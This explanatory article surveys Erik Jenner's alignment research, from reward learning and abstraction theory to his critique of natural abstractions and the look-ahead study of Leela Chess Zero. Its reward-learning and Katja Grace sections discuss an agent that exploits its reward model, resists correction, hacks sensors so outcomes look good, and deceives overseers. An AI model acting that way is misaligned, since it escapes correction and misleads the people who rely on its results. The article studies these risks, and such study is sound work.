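# Erik Jenner's writing on interpretability and alignment research agendas

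## Who Erik Jenner is and what he writes about

Erik Jenner is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. He works at Google DeepMind and was previously a PhD student at UC Berkeley. Much of his writing is about one problem, which is that an AI system can produce results that look good to the people checking them but aren't, and people may not be able to tell from the results alone. He first studied this problem through the rewards that people use to train such systems. Later he turned to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network.

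Jenner studied physics as an undergraduate at Heidelberg and then did a master's in artificial intelligence at Amsterdam, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jenner* page, which lists him as an incoming Berkeley PhD student in its class of 2022. His adviser was Stuart Russell, and he was based at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where he had already worked on reward learning. In February 2025 he joined DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team, where his work centres on AI control, or safeguards that do not assume a model is aligned. He has also worked with over a dozen mentees through MATS (a research training programme), CHAI internships and other schemes, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner* page.

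Jenner has a personal website and posts his technical papers on the preprint server arXiv. His essays are mostly on LessWrong, a community blog with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and its more specialised sister site, the Alignment Forum. His page on GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to LessWrong, lists his posts in date order and shows how his interests have changed. Up to 2022 he wrote about reward learning. From October 2022 to mid-2023 he wrote mainly theory, on what it means to describe a computation abstractly and on John Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda. From 2024 he wrote mostly about experiments, including a study of a chess-playing network and work on detecting when a model acts for unusual reasons. These periods overlap, though. In March 2023, for example, he posted about whether the chatbot Sydney could keep track of a chess board.

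### Reward learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function sets how much each step earns. Nobody can write down a reward function for a task like "be a helpful assistant". In reward learning, researchers instead train a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgements, and use its predictions as the agent's reward.

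Very different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Suppose we give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. Along any long path the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This depends on the starting state and not on what the agent does, so the best behaviour doesn't change. Adding these terms is called potential shaping, and in a 2022 paper Jenner, Herke van Hoof and Adam Gleave treated it as the counterpart of a gradient in calculus. A later version of the paper fixes a mistake in a proof that had affected several results. Jenner also worked with Gleave on preprocessing reward functions to make them easier for people to read.

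Erik Jenner's page at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, lists two more projects of this kind. "imitation", from September 2022, is a software package of standard algorithms for learning from demonstrations and preferences. STARC, dated April 2024, is a family of pseudometrics for measuring how far apart two reward functions are. A pseudometric can assign zero distance to two different things, which is useful when two functions differ only in ways that do not matter.

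Of Jenner's essays from this period, *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning*, from April 2022, best explains his later worries. He deliberately makes generous assumptions. He assumes that a perfect reward signal exists but is too expensive to use at every step, for example because it needs human feedback, so a reward model stands in for it. The agent tries to score well on the reward model rather than pursuing some strange goal it has picked up. It can also plan, so it can find high-reward action sequences it has never tried.

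Things can still go very wrong, because the reward model will be mistaken about some situations unlike any in its training data. Jenner compares this to what happens when researchers adjust an image to maximize a classifier's "dog" score. They get a pattern that at best vaguely resembles a Dalmatian. The space of weird inputs is enormous, and a function that fits the training data will probably score some of them higher than any real dog. A capable planner could similarly find situations that its reward model wrongly scores very highly. In Jenner's most concrete version, the agent gets read access to the reward model's weights, searches for states with extreme scores and then looks for actions that lead to them. He thinks this exact plan is too specific to be likely, but uses it to illustrate the general possibility.

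The usual remedy is to keep training the reward model while the agent learns, so that people can correct new exploits as they appear. Jenner responds that a planner may need only one attempt. If the first plan it executes is catastrophic, the correction comes too late. An agent that foresees the correction also has a reason to prevent it, because replacing the current reward model scores badly under that model.

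He goes through several repairs and is happy with none of them:

- Penalise outcomes unlike anything seen before. People only have to recognise that something is strange, which is easier than scoring it. But the agent now has a reason to keep the world from changing, and good futures are strange too.
- Learn a whole distribution of reward functions and maximise the average, which fails if they all err in the same direction. Maximising the worst case instead amounts to penalising novelty again.
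- Keep the agent close to behaviour that people already accept. OpenAI's work on summarisation did this with a penalty on how far the trained policy strayed from a supervised baseline. A tight leash costs usefulness, and a loose one may still admit bad plans.

His best guess was that the problem is serious and needs deliberate work, at least for agents that can plan in this way. He was less sure whether it can be fixed within reward learning, and he allowed that better models might simply turn out to be robust enough.

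Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking: a proxy reward is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes the change Jenner was worried about, from systems that stumble on exploits to models that reason about how people evaluate them and deliberately exploit that evaluation. By contrast, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training runs in which models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for hacks. Those runs measured the gap between a secure and an insecure automatic checker. Jenner's case involves a learned model of human judgement and a planner that makes one mistake, so slow learning by trial and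 error is weak evidence about it.

### The reply to Katja Grace

Jenner's reasons for thinking this work matters are clearest in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022), published in October 2022. That August, Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, had published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a long list of holes in the standard argument for existential risk from AI. As Grace describes that argument, superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be terrible by human standards, and so the future will probably be terrible. Jenner and Treutlein defend a version of the conclusion. They argue that if AI development continues without big advances in alignment, it will probably lead to an existential catastrophe eventually, though they leave the timing open.

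Grace's first group of objections concerns goals. She argues that an AI system could be good at bringing something about without maximising anything, much as a large bundle of reflexes might keep a house tidy. She calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents" and thinks the market may prefer them. Jenner and Treutlein reply that the danger depends on how hard the objective is. Driving a car from A to B doesn't require a dangerous system. But a system that reliably does what all of humanity currently cannot do must, almost by definition, find new ways to reach its objective, and many of these involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also keeps making objectives harder, since it is harder to win an election against an opponent with a powerful ad-placement AI. Grace also doubts that the pressures towards goal-directedness are strong enough to reach the dangerous level. Jenner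 and Treutlein fall back on the claim that getting the world to a permanently safe state is itself a hard enough objective to be dangerous, and they admit that this rests on "fuzzy intuitions".

Grace points out that humans' values differ from one another without disaster, so an AI whose values are slightly off might be fine too. Jenner and his coauthor agree when the error is small everywhere. Suppose the true utility U and the AI's version U′ never differ by more than ε. Let s* be the best outcome under U and s′ the best under U′. Then U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε, so the loss is at most 2ε. They worry instead about errors that are tiny in ordinary cases but huge in a few. For example, an AI might hack all the sensors so that everything looks fine to the people watching. A reward built from human approval can be right nearly everywhere and still rate that outcome highest.

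They use the same example against two related objections: that training will bring AI values close to human ones, and that value may not be fragile. They argue that more data does not help if the training signal fails to distinguish "things are good" from "things look good". Grace had offered face generators as evidence that networks learn subtle things well. They reply that generating a typical face only requires sampling from existing examples, and no such examples exist for superhuman performance. The obvious way to go beyond the examples is to optimise against a learned scoring model, but the image that a face detector scores highest is not a face. To the objection that AI systems may have only short-term goals, they reply that a horizon of a few years is long enough if taking over the world takes less than a year.

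Grace's third group has nine counterarguments about whether AI could overpower humanity, for instance that human power comes more from society than from individual intelligence, or that people with AI tools may keep pace. Grace defined superhuman AI as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, but Jenner and Treutlein discuss systems that keep improving until some can overpower everyone. The only one of the nine they address individually is "headroom", the question of how much room there is above human performance, and they see plenty in the tasks that matter. Grace's last counterargument is that the same reasoning would prove corporations an existential threat too. Jenner and Treutlein answer that corporations have no clear way to outgrow humanity, because they consist of relatively few people who only partly agree and must spend effort coordinating.

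The reply is thinnest on the third group, as commenters on the Alignment Forum noticed. One objected that the level of capability needed for a takeover will keep changing, since people will get better at controlling AI and can use some systems to check others. The commenter compared this to soldiers, who have grown vastly more powerful over the centuries without any single soldier being able to seize a country. Jenner conceded that the reply "doesn't address this well". He also worried that progress might be too fast for society to adapt, or that AIs might stay within the law while humans, still the owners on paper, find it harder and harder to get what they want. Another commenter thought the reply had answered the claim that AI never becomes dangerous, when Grace's better argument was that things go fine if progress is slow. Jenner had not read her that way, but he doubted that slowness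 helps much, because deception would defeat trial and error at any speed. He accepted the commenter's point that safety need not mean reaching one permanently secure state.

Grace seems not to have been persuaded. Van der Merwe and Stafforini linked to the reply in an issue of their newsletter that also included an interview with her, in which she said she had heard no decisive argument on any of these points. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, the hosts raised the maximally face-like image without mentioning Jenner. She said it left her somewhat confused, since if the maximised version looks wrong and another version looks right, people would presumably use the one that looks right. That is a fair answer when people can see the difference, but it does not address the case of hacked sensors, where the bad version also looks right.

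### Looking inside the network

When two situations look the same from outside, the network's internal computation may still contain evidence that separates them. A very small network that takes two numbers, x and y, and returns the distance between them can illustrate the terms. It has two units, a = max(0, x − y) and b = max(0, y − x), and its output is a + b. For the input (5, 3), a is 2 and b is 0, and for (3, 5), a is 0 and b is 2. These values are the activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes one input. The weights are multipliers that are learned in training and stay the same from input to input. In this network, each weight is 1 or −1.

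Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computation inside it. In this case, the explanation is that one unit measures how far x exceeds y, the other measures how far y exceeds x, and the output adds them. A circuit is a part of the network that is enough to explain one of its behaviours. For example, unit a and its connections account for everything the network does when x is larger. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard for explanations in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, requiring them to be causal and falsifiable, among other things.

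Real networks are too big to explain unit by unit, so researchers have to discard some information. In December 2022 Jenner posted an essay on two ways of doing this, which he named after operations on sets. A subset keeps some elements and drops the rest, whereas a quotient keeps them all but treats certain elements as the same. For example, one chapter of a book is a subset of its text and preserves the exact wording of those pages, while a summary is more like a quotient because it covers the whole book without preserving the wording.

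In the small network, the subset approach keeps only unit a, which gives the exact answer when x is at least y and a useless zero otherwise. A quotient could instead record only whether each unit is zero or positive, so that the states (2, 0) and (7, 0) count as the same. This description covers every input, but it predicts only whether the output is zero, not how large it is. Jenner describes the difference using the function f: X → Y that a network computes. The first approach tends to give f restricted to some of the inputs, and the second gives f with its outputs grouped into classes, X → Y/∼. Both must describe the algorithm the network actually uses, so fitting a simpler function to its outputs doesn't count as either approach.

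Jenner thought most interpretability research at the time was on the subset side. A typical example is the work that explained how the language model GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a certain kind of sentence. The familiar account of image networks, in which early layers detect curves and later layers assemble them into objects, is a quotient. The two can also overlap, as when researchers reverse-engineered a network that does modular addition so completely that the part they explained was nearly everything it does. Jenner wanted more high-level quotient work and could name only two clear examples, Daniel Filan's research on whether networks fall into clusters and some work on modularity by people Wentworth had mentored. He thought splitting a network into modules would also have a practical benefit, because different teams could study different modules, and they could start with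 the one that reasons about human psychology and leave simple perception for later.

One reader argued that the analogy should be reversed, because a single unit is a filter that applies to every input, whereas a broad model of a network holds only within some domain. The objection has some merit, since unit a does return a number for every pair. But Jenner had offered the link between parts of a network and sets of inputs only as a vague intuition with exceptions, and the distinction between the two kinds of simplification holds without it. The distinction doesn't include a test for quotients that would explain why grouping states by "zero or positive" is better than grouping them by, say, "odd or even". Jenner left the formal work to later posts.

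## Two theories of abstraction: Jenner's framework and his critique of John Wentworth's

In February 2023 Jenner proposed a test for quotients in *Research agenda*, a post about abstractions of computations. An abstraction of a computation is a simplified description that discards some information about its internal states. Programmers often use such descriptions to understand large programs like the Linux kernel, instead of reading the source code from top to bottom. Jenner wanted a general theory of abstractions, partly so that software could search a neural network for good ones. He didn't require people to understand the abstractions it found, because an automated checker might be able to use them anyway.

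### Jenner's framework

Jenner models a computation as a set M of memory states and a function f that turns each state into the next, plus rules for taking in an input, stopping and giving an output. An abstraction is a function A that sends each memory state to a simpler abstract state. It is consistent if some abstract step f′ satisfies A(f(m)) = f′(A(m)) for every memory state m, so that running a step and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then running the abstract step.

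Suppose a counter has states 0 to 99 and f(m) = m + 7, wrapping round at 100. Its last digit is a consistent abstraction: f′ adds 7 to the digit and drops any carry, so a state ending in 5 always leads to one ending in 2. The tens digit isn't consistent, because 10 and 15 both have tens digit 1, but 10 goes to 17 and 15 goes to 22. No f′ can therefore compute the next tens digit from the current one alone.

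Two useless abstractions also pass this test: one that keeps everything, with A(m) = m and f′ = f, and one that discards everything by sending every state to the same abstract state. To exclude them, Jenner also wanted an abstraction to be as small as possible and to predict the aspects of the output that someone cares about. He admitted that these two requirements were vague and that their vagueness obscured much of the difficulty.

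In a follow-up, he proved that for any information you want to keep, there is exactly one minimal consistent abstraction that contains it (apart from relabelling). For a finite machine, you can build it by starting with the information you want, adding whatever you need to predict it one step later, then whatever you need to predict that, until there is nothing to add. The counter's last digit needs no additions, but if you want the tens digit, you end up keeping the entire state, because any two different states will have different tens digits at some point.

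This helps much less than it seems to, as Jenner noticed after writing up the long proof. Suppose the counter stops at the first multiple of ten and outputs the tens digit, and we only care about that output. From 96 it goes to 3 and then 10, so it outputs 1. The minimal abstraction labels 96, 3 and 10 all "1", so its abstract step does nothing. This abstraction is consistent and as small as possible, but finding the label for 96 requires running the counter until it stops, and we learn nothing from the label about how the counter works.

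Jenner concluded that the map A must itself be simple to describe or compute, and his ordering of abstractions by information doesn't measure that simplicity. When a reader asked about the goal, he said he was much less convinced than before that such minimal abstractions were useful for anything. By then he was mostly thinking about mechanistic anomaly detection.

He had listed three other limits at the start. Real abstractions leak, so consistency should be approximate, probably with an abstract step that gives probabilities. One abstract step often corresponds to many steps of the real computation, which the definition doesn't allow. He expected moderate extensions to fix both. He was less sure about encoding, or how a computation is written down. A network's weights are hard for people to read even when there are few, and discarding information doesn't solve that. He hoped eventually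 to test the theory with Tracr, which compiles a program into a transformer's weights, by checking whether an algorithm could recover the program's structure. The post contained no theorems or experiments.

### Wentworth's agenda and the Telephone theorem

Jenner was looking for good simplifications of a given computation. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who also publishes mainly on LessWrong, was asking the broader question of why different minds should arrive at the same simplifications of the world. In March 2023 Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan published *Natural Abstractions*, a long summary and critique of Wentworth's work. Jenner wrote most of it, and Wentworth checked their account of his views. One of the three later recalled that many junior AI safety researchers had seemed excited about Wentworth's work, and that some had "a rosy picture" of its progress.

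They separate two claims that people often conflate. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions are functions of information that can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. A gear's rotation speed is redundant in this sense because you can work it out from any small patch of the gear, while the exact velocity of one atom is not redundant. Either hypothesis could be true without the other. For example, cognitive systems might learn similar abstractions for reasons that have little to do with redundancy.

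The universality hypothesis matters most for alignment. If AI systems learn human concepts by default, researchers have a better chance of finding those concepts inside a network. In the best case, those concepts include human values, and alignment mostly consists of pointing the system at the right concept.

Wentworth has formalised redundancy in more than one way. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, he imagines repeatedly discarding one genome from a collection and sampling a replacement that fits the others. A mutation found in a tenth of the other genomes appears in the replacement about a tenth of the time. Any information that survives endless rounds of this must have been stored in several places. A later definition uses the smallest variable that makes all the parts independent once you know it.

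His best-known result, the Telephone theorem, is about information passed along a chain, as in the children's game. Let M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on be variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. They might describe larger and larger shells around a gear. The argument, which Chan turned into a formal proof, goes roughly like this:

1. Passing a message on can't add information about where it started, so the information that Mₙ carries about M₁ never increases with n. It can't fall below zero either, so it settles towards some limit.
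2. The loss at each step therefore shrinks towards zero. Far along the chain, someone who knows Mₙ₊₁ would learn almost nothing more about M₁ from Mₙ.
3. So the best prediction of M₁ from Mₙ and the best prediction from Mₙ₊₁ become almost the same. These predictions converge, and they carry all the information about M₁ that survives.

Suppose each player passes on two bits, copying one perfectly and flipping the other 10% of the time. The copied bit never changes, but after ten steps the noisy bit matches the original only about 55% of the time, and with more steps this falls towards 50%, which is no better than chance. Wentworth interpreted the theorem to mean that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run, and that only exact constraints can conserve it. The theorem is weaker than that, because it allows neighbouring predictions to get closer and closer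 without ever being equal. It also doesn't limit how much information survives. If every player copies everything perfectly, the "summary" at the far end is the whole original message.

### Finite distances and natural latents

Jenner and colleagues objected that results about infinite distance miss most of the abstractions people use. For example, a gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, even though noise makes it undetectable from another galaxy. Wentworth completely agreed and had already been working on the finite case for a couple of months. He defended his informal proofs by saying that he hadn't known the right way to handle finite approximations, so he had seen little value in polishing proofs he would have to replace. Jenner sympathised, but expected most of the work to lie in getting from these ideas to non-trivial finite statements. Wentworth later told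 him, "Perhaps your instincts here are better than mine!", because the finite case had been harder than he expected.

By the end of 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell had set out a new framework in *Natural Latents: The Math*. They presented its treatment of approximation as a major piece that had been missing. A latent is a variable in someone's model that they don't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. A latent is natural over two observed things, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know the latent. The second, redundancy, is that you can work out the latent from either one alone. For two well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium, temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately.

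In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use this to study translation between two agents, Alice and Bob. Both make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents, each of which must satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when hers is natural.

The proof starts from the fact that Bob's latent must capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice can determine her latent from either variable alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must determine it. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know X₁. For Alice's guarantee to hold, X₁ must then determine her latent. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so X₂ must determine her latent too, which establishes redundancy.

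The theorem also works with small errors. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips and notes which side won each batch. One batch nearly always predicts the winner of the other, with about 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average. The coin's true bias then determines the winner to within about the same error.

This answers a good part of the objection, since X₁ and X₂ can be two patches of a single gear and nothing has to go to infinity. Its weak point is that Alice and Bob must make exactly the same predictions, and a small discrepancy can matter a great deal, as the title *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* indicates. The critics had also asked whether abstractions come in clearly separate levels or form a continuum. The 2025 paper covers a favourable case, a process in which some features stay fixed over a period while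 everything else is scrambled, but it doesn't establish how common such cases are.

### Encoding and the choice of variables

All of these results measure information, and information theory ignores how hard that information is to extract. Jenner and colleagues illustrate this with a one-way permutation, a function that shuffles the possible inputs and is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. X and its shuffled version contain the same information. If one mind stores X and another stores the shuffled version, they share an abstraction by the information measure, but nobody could feasibly translate from the second to the first. This gap is serious because the hope for alignment depends on people being able to recognise an AI's concepts.

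Wentworth agreed with this too and called it the main thing he was working on. The 2025 theorem doesn't close the gap, because it guarantees only that some function takes Bob's latent to Alice's, and that function could be arbitrarily hard to compute. In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell promise translation only "in principle" and leave the agents the hard work of matching words to latents. Jenner had also left encoding out of his own framework, so neither theory helps with this problem.

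Encoding also came up in an argument about interpretability. Wentworth thinks the main difficulty is matching a network's parts to things in the world. The critics also wanted to make those matches, but thought that tracing circuits already helps, because people understand a network's inputs and can follow what the network does with them. Wentworth answered that a whole network is a large circuit with inputs we understand, so if tracing from known inputs were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. He thought it worked for small circuits like edge detectors and failed as circuits grew. Jenner agreed about the existing examples, though not necessarily about how to scale them up.

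A separate problem is that all the definitions assume someone has already chosen how to divide the system into variables, and a different choice can give a different answer. In the critics' example, two particles are either both on the right or both on the left. To make this precise, let s be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and put the particles at X₁ = s + e₁ and X₂ = s + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are small independent Gaussian errors with the same variance. The sign of either position almost always reveals s, so the positions share about one bit of information.

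We can also describe the same particles by their average, s + (e₁ + e₂)/2, and their difference, e₁ − e₂. The covariance of e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂ is Var(e₁) − Var(e₂), which is zero. Because the errors are Gaussian, zero covariance makes the sum and the difference independent. Since s is also independent of both errors, the average and the difference share no information. We can compute either description from the other, but only the original one contains redundant information.

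Wentworth wasn't worried about this because physical influences are local, which he argued gives a strongly preferred way of dividing the world into variables. In his view, it makes little sense to mix the states of distant patches into one variable, and how you describe each patch internally makes no difference. Jenner replied that physicists reasonably describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. He also pointed out that a long series of overlapping local changes can add up to one that mixes many variables.

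Wentworth and Lorell need Alice and Bob to agree on some way of splitting up what they observe, and in the 2025 paper they assume this agreement. In the two-particle example, s is very nearly a natural latent over the positions, but not over their average and difference, because the difference reveals nothing about s. Someone using the average and difference needs no latent at all. Locality may well determine how to split up gears and gases, but it is less clear what it would pick out inside a neural network, where almost any unit can affect any unit in the next layer.

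### Missing proofs and few experiments

Jenner and colleagues also warned readers against treating the theorems as evidence for the main hypotheses. No theorem showed that training or evolution leads minds to natural abstractions, that these abstractions form a discrete set (so that minds use a gear's speed and its temperature rather than some arbitrary mixture of the two), or that the surviving summaries are small. Wentworth had once called the last claim "basically proven", but he conceded that he had been overexcited. He had assumed from his experience with physics that exact constraints would be low-dimensional, and he now thought this arguably false in general.

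Natural latents address only part of this. The translation theorem explains why a natural latent would be useful to a mind. The 2025 paper offers intuitive arguments that minds do have them, for instance that a system with limited bandwidth should favour the smallest variable that serves its purpose. The theory still doesn't explain discreteness, because it treats two latents as the same whenever each determines the other. Speed and temperature together count as the same latent as their sum and difference (in suitable units), so the theory doesn't single out the pair that people actually use.

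The critics also wanted more precise statements, partly because precision makes mistakes easier for other people to find. Wentworth thought academics formalise too early, to make their work defensible. Jenner admitted doing this in some of his own papers, but still thought more precision would get Wentworth to true results faster. Wentworth had already told the critics about two faulty proofs, and he thought there was an 80% chance that one of the statements was itself false.

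Later events support Jenner's side. The 2025 paper requires each observation to determine the latent, but Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser, "stochastic" condition. A stochastic latent can be like the temperature when it affects both whether your mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, checking your skin adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature, but you still don't know it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, so does a good deterministic one, such as "cold enough for the mirror to fog". They announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and expected to build nearly all their later work on it.

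Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), report finding a fatal flaw after about 20 hours of working through the proof. One step could introduce unlimited error. They still believed the conjecture, because in their numerical searches the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one. In August 2026, with help from language models, Lorell proved it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof guarantees a deterministic latent with at most 1,771 times the total error of the stochastic one, and further work soon reduced that factor to 96.

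So the conjecture is true, but the guarantee is too loose to be very useful. With a factor of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits only guarantees that there is a deterministic one with an error of at most 0.96 bits. The two particles share about one bit, so ignoring s would be almost as good. The true factor is probably far smaller, though it is at least 1.948, a little more than Harwood and Gillen's searches suggested.

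The shortage of experiments has changed least. Wentworth describes the natural abstraction hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and three times in 2021 he sounded optimistic about testing it soon, but by March 2023 there had been no major test. The critics thought ordinary interpretability research was making more progress on universality, though with mixed results. Image networks often develop similar circuits, but networks trained on the same simple algebra task can learn different representations. The critics suggested looking for redundant information in images of handwritten digits and checking whether it matched the digit and the writing style. Wentworth liked the idea and had run some simple checks on networks trained on such images, but he said he ran experiments to find the right answers quickly, not to produce impressive proof.

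The 2025 paper is still almost entirely theory. Its evidence that minds converge comes from other work, such as studies that find similar representations in different networks. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth argues that trial and error rarely works well until theory has narrowed the search, and proposes to get feedback by checking the mathematics against ordinary physical systems. As a fairly easy test on real data, Wentworth and Lorell suggest searching datasets for three variables where knowing any one makes the other two independent, the pattern that a stochastic natural latent would produce.

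## Testing claims about what a network computes

Anyone who proposes a simplified description of a network has to check that the network works that way. Comparing outputs isn't enough, because two different computations can give the same answers. A better check is to change some activations partway through and see whether the output responds as the description predicts. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, June 2023) describes three tests built on similar ideas. All three treat an explanation as a diagram of steps, each corresponding to a part of the network.

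### Three tests that can disagree

- Causal scrubbing, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, changes only the network. The tester replaces activations with ones from other inputs, choosing inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation leaves out some unit, the tester can use any input for that unit. The explanation passes if the network's average result stays the same.
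- Atticus Geiger and colleagues, whose method comes from the theory of causal abstraction, make the same swap in the network and in the explanation. The explanation passes if the two then give the same output, and its score is the share of random swaps for which they do.
- Locally consistent abstractions are Jenner's own version. Software learns a translation from activations to the explanation's variables, and the explanation passes if each step meets the consistency condition from his abstraction framework. Effects further downstream don't count.

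One of the post's examples is a network with two copies of the same mechanism. Suppose units c and d each compute the distance between two numbers, and the network outputs their average, (c + d)/2. Someone proposes the explanation that the network computes c and outputs it, which leaves out d.

This explanation is locally consistent when all the activations come from one input, because c and d are equal and their average is c. But it fails Geiger's test. On the input (5, 3), c and d are both 2. If we replace c with its value on (9, 2), which is 7, the explanation predicts an output of 7, but the network gives (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5.

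Under causal scrubbing, the tester can leave c at 2 and set d to 7, because d plays no part in the explanation. The network again outputs 4.5, but the right answer is 2. Researchers usually apply causal scrubbing to a network's error. Here the error has gone up, so the explanation fails. If they applied it to the raw output, the explanation would pass, because the test compares averages over many inputs, and outputs that are too high cancel out those that are too low.

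The explanation predicts every normal output correctly but misses half of what produces them. That may be fine for someone who only wants predictions, but not for someone who plans to edit the network. Tests that check only the final output have the opposite weakness, since they can pass explanations that include invented steps with no effect on that output. Causal scrubbing even passes an "explanation" in which every detail of every activation matters, because it then permits no swaps. So passing one test is little evidence for an explanation unless you know which errors that test can miss.

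It also isn't clear that an explanation should have to pass every test. Jenner pointed out that stricter tests make acceptable explanations larger and harder to find, and that an explanation meant for flagging anomalies should fail on unusual inputs. Strict tests can also penalise good approximations. If a network simulates a double pendulum and the explanation runs the same simulation with slightly less precise numbers, each step is almost right, but the two outputs eventually become unrelated.

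### Looking for look-ahead in a chess network

These tests need an explanation detailed enough to draw as a diagram, which is hard to get for complex behaviour in a large network. Jenner wanted a similarly rigorous standard for rougher explanations. He decided to see where he got stuck on a practical problem first, and chose the question of whether a chess-playing network considers future moves or relies only on rules of thumb about the current board. In June 2024, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues reported in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network does look ahead in some positions.

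The researchers studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a deep neural network. Leela normally pairs its network with a separate program that searches possible moves. The researchers used the network alone, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single pass from the board to a probability for each legal move. Even without search, a slightly smaller version has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs. Chess was a good compromise between practicality and realism. It was practical because programmers already know how to write look-ahead for chess, so the researchers knew what to look for. It was realistic because Leela's developers had trained it to play well, not to demonstrate look-ahead.

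Leela's design also helped. Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, but it has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares rather than for each word. It scores a move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The researchers guessed that Leela might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

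They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation of at least three moves (counting each side's turn as one move). They discarded any puzzle where a much weaker network gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning player's moves. Of the rest, they kept only those where Leela gave at least 50% to each of these moves, and where the weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the line was fairly forced. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

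In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

The researchers made a small change to each board, such as adding a pawn, that made Leela rate the winning move much lower but barely changed the weak network's rating. They then used activation patching, which meant running Leela on the original board and replacing the activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. In the example, the altered square h6 mattered most in early layers, h4 in middle layers and g6 in late layers.

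The same pattern held on average across the dataset. The researchers measured effects in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square left 61 other squares in each puzzle. Patching the most important of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to about 37%.

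**Attention heads.** An attention head moves information between squares, using a 64 × 64 grid of numbers that set how much each square takes from every other. One head, L12H12, stood out in the patching results. It often moved information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). Setting the one number that controls this transfer to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect.

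Other heads follow the way pieces move. The researchers identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 in the network. On puzzles with longer continuations, they stopped the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of the square where that piece lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. This suggests that Leela uses these heads to work out what the piece would do from that square.

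The researchers also trained a probe to predict where the third move lands. It gives each square y the score (Uh_y) · (Vh_t), where h_y and h_t are the activations on that square and on the first move's landing square, and U and V are learned matrices. They trained it on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. It was right 92% of the time using activations after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. The information is therefore easy to read from the trained network, and the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself. The patching and attention experiments can show that Leela uses the information, which a probe can't.

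### Look-ahead or pattern recognition?

The evidence is strong for the selected puzzles, but they are unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, and for L12H12 the comparison reversed, with the 4,095 other numbers mattering more than the one that links the two moves. Jenner also said that, anecdotally, these mechanisms were much less common in random positions.

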